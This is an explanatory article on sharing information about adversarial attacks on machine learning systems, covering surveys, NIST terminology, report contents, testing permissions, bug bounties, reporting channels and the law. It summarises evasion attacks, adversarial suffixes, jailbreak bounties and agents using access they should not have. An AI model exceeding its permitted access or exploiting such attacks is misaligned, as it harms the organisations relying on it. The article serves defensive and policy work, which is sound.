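Eight of the 12 had worked with neural networks. Five of them thought poisoning was the most likely attack on one, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering the model. Poisoning was also the main worry among the 28 organisations in 2020. For a bank's fraud model, though, altered inputs are probably the greater danger, so a company that followed its staff's instincts might protect the training data and neglect the inputs.

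Kakkad and colleagues also gave 15 students two "capture the flag" challenges, in which people attack a deliberately weak system to find a hidden code. Nine students had learned about web attacks from earlier challenges of this kind and nine about cryptography, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. The students had volunteered as security enthusiasts, and the study didn't test whether they could then protect a model.

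### Common terms

Even when the two groups talk, they may use the same words differently. A security tester usually starts a black-box test with no inside knowledge and tests the whole system. A black-box attacker in a machine learning paper may know the features, have similar training data and send 100,000 free queries to the model alone. A manager who hears that a system "passed black-box testing" can't tell which kind of test was run.

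The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the type of model, the stage in the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A security analyst and a data scientist could use these categories to agree on a description of the Gmail test as an evasion of a deployed system by someone who had one component's weights and could see only whether the email arrived.

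The draft successor, SP 2400-102, came out on 9 November 2026, and Vassilev and colleagues are accepting comments until 18 December. It keeps the same basic hierarchy, and NIST has added a separate index of attacks on agents, the draft's main subject, so that a report can cite an exact entry. The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", short for "Super Intelligence".

The index should be useful, but the new name may not be. Most people use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and a bank employee who looks after a fraud model might not realise that guidance on "SI systems" applies to it. Teams whose models only classify may also find the 2025 edition a better fit. Because two editions are in use, a report should name the edition whose terms it uses.

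### Reports that other people can use

When a programmer learns that a web form lets strangers log in, they can fix the code and release a new version. The flaw gets an identifier in a public catalogue, and customers can check whether they have the fixed version.

Correcting one line of code rarely fixes a flaw in a model. Retraining may stop one adversarial example but leave thousands of others, or create new ones. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes the same point about AI agents in Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026). He says that when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish".

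In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. On that view, a model's owner should expect to receive reports for as long as the model is in use.

A report about a model therefore has to describe how often an attack works and under what conditions. Earlier tests show how much can depend on each detail.

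| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version of the system | The same search succeeded 36.6% of the time against Jev 1.13 and 31.6% against Jev 1.14 |
| The attacker's access | Changing ten bytes fooled Magika at least 90% of the time with its weights, and 35% of the time with one substitute |
| Number of queries | DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 55.0% of images within 50 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000 |
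| The original and altered inputs | One suffix changed 10% of Jev's answers about news stories, and a suffix found on other material changed at least 90% |
| Successes and failures | Bounce's median of 8 queries left out the 78% of images on which it failed |
| Effect on the decision | DiffSign's false signs appeared on the displays of real cars, but the researchers tested braking only in a simulator |

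The success rate also determines how much work it takes to check a fix. A tester can often confirm a software patch by running the old attack once. But to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 37% success rate from a 32% one, a tester needs about 1,400 independent attempts on each version of the model. If 20 attempts after the fix all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

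An owner who gets only one altered picture can't do any of this. The owner needs the method, or at least a few hundred of the inputs it produced. A criminal would want those inputs too, so who receives the full report matters as much as its contents.

### Permission to test

To fill in such a report, a researcher often has to attack a system that belongs to someone else. Sending thousands of altered images to a hosted service may break its terms of use. In the United States, it may raise questions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research. But a company can still sue, and it isn't clear that making a system mislabel a photograph counts as security research.

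A stateful detector that works well will also catch honest testers, because they measure a decision boundary with the same series of nearly identical queries that a criminal sends. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two kinds of safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules and a promise not to suspend their accounts.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy, goes further. It proposes that:

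- researchers use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules while testing;
- companies that provide general-purpose AI accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect the people who send them;
- a shared system passes each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

The last proposal addresses the problem of notifying every affected company, which is harder when an attack transfers between models. In the VISTA tests, images made with public encoders misled models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A researcher who told only one of the three would leave the others exposed. Companies that build products on those models might never hear about the attack, and the researcher has no way of knowing who they are. The CERT Coordination Center already coordinates this kind of notification for ordinary software.

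These proposals suit a chatbot better than a bank. Anyone can open an account with a chatbot and test it without harming other users, but every query to a live card fraud system is a real payment. A bank would have to give testers a separate copy of its decision process, with invented customers but the real rules and thresholds. Testers who had the model without the rules would learn little about how the bank makes its decisions.

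Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, have been slow to cover models. When OpenAI opened its bounty program in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of its models' answers. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many forbidden topics. A company running such a program has to decide what counts as one flaw, because an automated search can produce hundreds of suffixes that all exploit the same weakness. It could pay for the method of finding suffixes rather than for each suffix, and only if the method reaches a certain success rate on inputs the company chooses.

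### Working on the same system

Outsiders who have permission to test a system may still not understand how it makes decisions. In their 2022 paper, Apruzzese and colleagues, who came from universities and companies, argued that researchers and companies should work together directly, as the team had done to study the phishing detector.

They also want papers to include a schematic of the whole system, showing where the model sits and what an attacker can reach. For the toy fraud model, the schematic would show the amount, the hourly count and the account's age going into the model, and the score going to a threshold. The merchant's rules would sit beside the threshold, and the card issuer, which can also refuse the payment, would come last.

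In that drawing, the machine learning specialist might notice that "blocked" can come from the issuer, in which case an attacker searching for the model's boundary is partly measuring another company's system. The security specialist might notice that a payment of $999 avoids the review rule, whatever the model does. Neither discovery requires a new attack, but one person working alone could easily miss one.

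Apruzzese and colleagues' third proposal borrows the "just culture" of aviation, where people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. They want researchers to publish their code under the same norm, so that others can find errors in it without causing a scandal. A company could treat its own staff the same way, because an engineer who expects blame when someone fools a model has a reason to describe the case as an ordinary misclassification.

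The professionals in Kakkad and colleagues' survey made similar suggestions. One recommended "purple teaming", in which those who attack a system and those who defend it work together. Others suggested hiring attackers or training machine learning engineers in security. About two thirds thought that security measures would mainly affect a model's accuracy. Some measures do affect it, as adversarial training did for Magika. But limiting attempts, holding a doubtful attachment or checking a large payment does not change the model's accuracy, and a team of machine learning engineers may not think of these measures first.

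Close cooperation has a drawback for everyone else because the company chooses its partners and can influence what they publish. For example, OpenAI asked the researchers who measured its models to withhold two of the results. Independent researchers remain a useful check on those who work with a company.

### Where a report can go

A bank that discovers a new adversarial attack can report it to several places, but most are unfinished or deal mainly with other subjects.

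In October 2024 MITRE added a private channel, AI Incident Sharing, alongside its public ATLAS catalogue. Organisations can submit incidents there, and those MITRE accepts as members can receive anonymised reports from others.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook sets out what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about an attack on an AI system, and what the agency will do with the information. About 150 specialists took part in the exercises that informed it.

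CISA has since had trouble. In February 2026 it was trying to refill its depleted ranks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In November it was conspicuously missing from the White House's new AI task force, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could stumble in its work with companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA does have a new framework for working with those companies, ANCHOR-CI, which it set up in July to expand information sharing, according to Edwards (2026) in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*.

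Many US industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, where competitors warn each other about attacks. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen said that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies and that there was no timeline. He called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

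IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, had already objected in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which argues for using the centres that exist. Banks already trust their own centre, and it understands the consequences of a false approval. But an altered image that gets past a bank's document check might also get past a hospital's or an insurer's, and a centre for one sector might never warn the others.

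The White House moved faster on a related problem, the flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software. In July 2026 it set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share these flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). On 12 November the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Both efforts deal mainly with AI as an attacker's tool, so they may not cover attacks that use no AI, such as a man fooling a face check by wearing a wig.

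Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement does not cover the banks and clinics that use the developers' models.

In August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is the closest match to what those users need. Members would report incidents and near misses confidentially. The exchange would examine the whole system around a model, including the people who operate it, and no single vendor could control the findings. It might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies could run. SAFE is still a draft, and its backers have invited others to help develop the guidelines.

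Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable information to share. An attacker who fails 200 times to pass an identity check leaves a record of what they tried, without causing a loss that anyone has to explain. The phishing pages with blurred logos, all from one company's logs, were this kind of evidence.

### What the law protects and requires

A US company that shares details of an attack relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits the company's liability, protects it under antitrust law and exempts what it shares from disclosure rules. Congress has let the law lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A temporary extension then moved its expiry to 11 December 2026.

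On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the information-sharing law again, as Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. The House had already passed a defence bill in July that would renew the law for ten years, and 35 business groups signed a letter in support (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The obstacle is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul is due to give up the chair in 2027.

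Renewing the law wouldn't settle whether it covers attacks on models. The law protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which include methods of defeating a security control. A trick that gets malware past Gmail probably qualifies, but a sticker that changes how a car reads a sign, or a loan application with carefully chosen entries, may not. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, consulted experts for a November 2026 report. According to Bureaucracy Times's summary, the experts said AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the law predates generative AI. They also named uncertainty about liability as a main reason companies are reluctant to share information.

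Compulsory reporting may soon supplement voluntary sharing in the United States. A separate law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for issuing the detailed rule. The White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026.

The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Models that assess creditworthiness or protect the operation of a power grid are high-risk. However, the act exempts models that detect financial fraud and those that only verify a person's claimed identity, and it leaves cars largely to vehicle regulations. The reporting duty would therefore not cover the identity checks involved in the largest frauds on record.

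The duty was set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for credit and power grids until as late as December 2027. The duty also applies only after serious harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so it doesn't cover near misses or attacks that cost a lender a few thousand euros at a time.

Other European rules fill some of the gaps. Since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act covers antivirus programs that use neural networks, so if criminals had used the Cylance trick in Europe after that date, the program's maker would probably have had to report it. Another law has required banks to report major computer incidents since January 2025,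 although a bank might record a series of forged loan applications as ordinary fraud.

### How much could sharing save?

A simple model shows when a warning is worth most. Suppose that N companies use the same identity check and that criminals attack all of them with the same trick. On its own, a company takes T days on average to notice, with the same chance each day, and then r days to fix the problem. Without sharing, the average company is exposed for

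T + r days.

If the first company to notice warns the others at once, the average wait falls to T/N, and the exposure to

T/N + r days.

With 20 companies, 100 days to notice and 5 days to fix, sharing cuts the exposure from 105 days to 10. If the fix takes 90 days because someone has to retrain the model, the exposure falls from 190 days to 95. Sharing reduces only the time before discovery, so it helps most when a company can fix the problem quickly, with a new rule or a changed threshold.

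Phishing provides evidence for this effect. Banks often hire specialist companies to get fake websites taken down. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, compared the lists of sites that two of these companies and other sources had collected over six months. Each company did not know about many sites that others had already found, or learned of them late, so those sites stayed online longer.

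A web address is unusually easy to share because it means the same thing to everyone and the recipient can act on it within minutes. A warning about a particular adversarial example, such as a blurred logo or a garbled suffix, goes out of date faster because an attacker can replace the example with a slightly different one. A warning about the attacker's method lasts longer but takes more work to use.

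For machine learning, the evidence is mostly single cases, such as the changes Google, Cylance and OpenAI made after researchers demonstrated attacks. These cases show that telling a model's owner about an attack can lead to a fix, but not that telling other companies prevents attacks on them. No data are available on successful attacks before and after companies began sharing.

The lapses in the 2015 law were a chance to study sharing in general. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange warnings, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change without a long-term extension. The 35 business groups wrote that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the law provides. Both have direct experience, but neither gave figures. Someone could count the warnings that companies exchanged before, during and after the six-week lapse in 2025. If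 the number stayed steady, that would suggest the law matters less than its supporters think, at least over a few weeks. The count wouldn't show whether the warnings prevented any harm.

### Objections

**Sharing helps attackers.** A report that describes an attack well enough to reproduce it is also a set of instructions. Suppose that, in the example above, criminals learn of the report and attack m times as often until the companies have fixed the problem. Sharing still reduces the total harm as long as

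T/N + mr < T + r.

If the fix takes 5 days, the companies are better off unless attacks increase more than twentyfold, but if it takes 90 days, they are worse off once attacks slightly more than double. Researchers therefore have good reason to tell the model's owner first and to withhold working attack code when a fix will be slow, as the researchers who attacked Gmail did. Secrecy protects much less when the attack is already common knowledge, like blurring a logo.

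**A useful warning rarely requires a company to reveal trade secrets.** A bank can report that accounts less than a month old are making three payments just below a certain limit without disclosing its fraud system's features, its weights or even the bank's name. A full schematic would show competitors how the system works and criminals where it is weak, so it can stay with the joint team that works on the system. However, a company that removes every sensitive detail may send out a warning too vague to act on.

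If a lender writes in a shared report that its model was easy to fool, a customer who lost money might use the report as evidence in court. Legal protection for shared reports partly addresses this risk, if the law is in force and covers the subject. But a company might share a report to gain that protection and then do nothing about the flaw. A reasonable rule would protect the act of sharing but keep the company liable for later harm it could have prevented.

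Competition authorities worry when rivals discuss how they run their businesses, but in 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. That information would include an adversarial suffix or a forged document. Banks would take a greater legal risk by agreeing on a common threshold for refusing loans or a list of customers to turn away, even to stop fraud.

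The objection that nobody will act on the reports is the hardest to answer, because much of the difficulty lies with the recipients. GAO has listed poor data and delays among the problems with threat information inside the US government. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine also called for more effective sharing in June 2026. Inside a company, a warning about a model can easily reach a security team that may not know how to test the model, while the people who could test it never see the warning.

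In the earlier example, if only a fifth of the 20 companies act on the warning and the rest wait until they notice the trick themselves, the average exposure falls from 105 days to 86 instead of 10. Each company therefore needs a named person who can both test the model and change the rules around it. An exchange should judge its usefulness by how many members changed something after a warning, because the number of warnings it sent is a poor measure.
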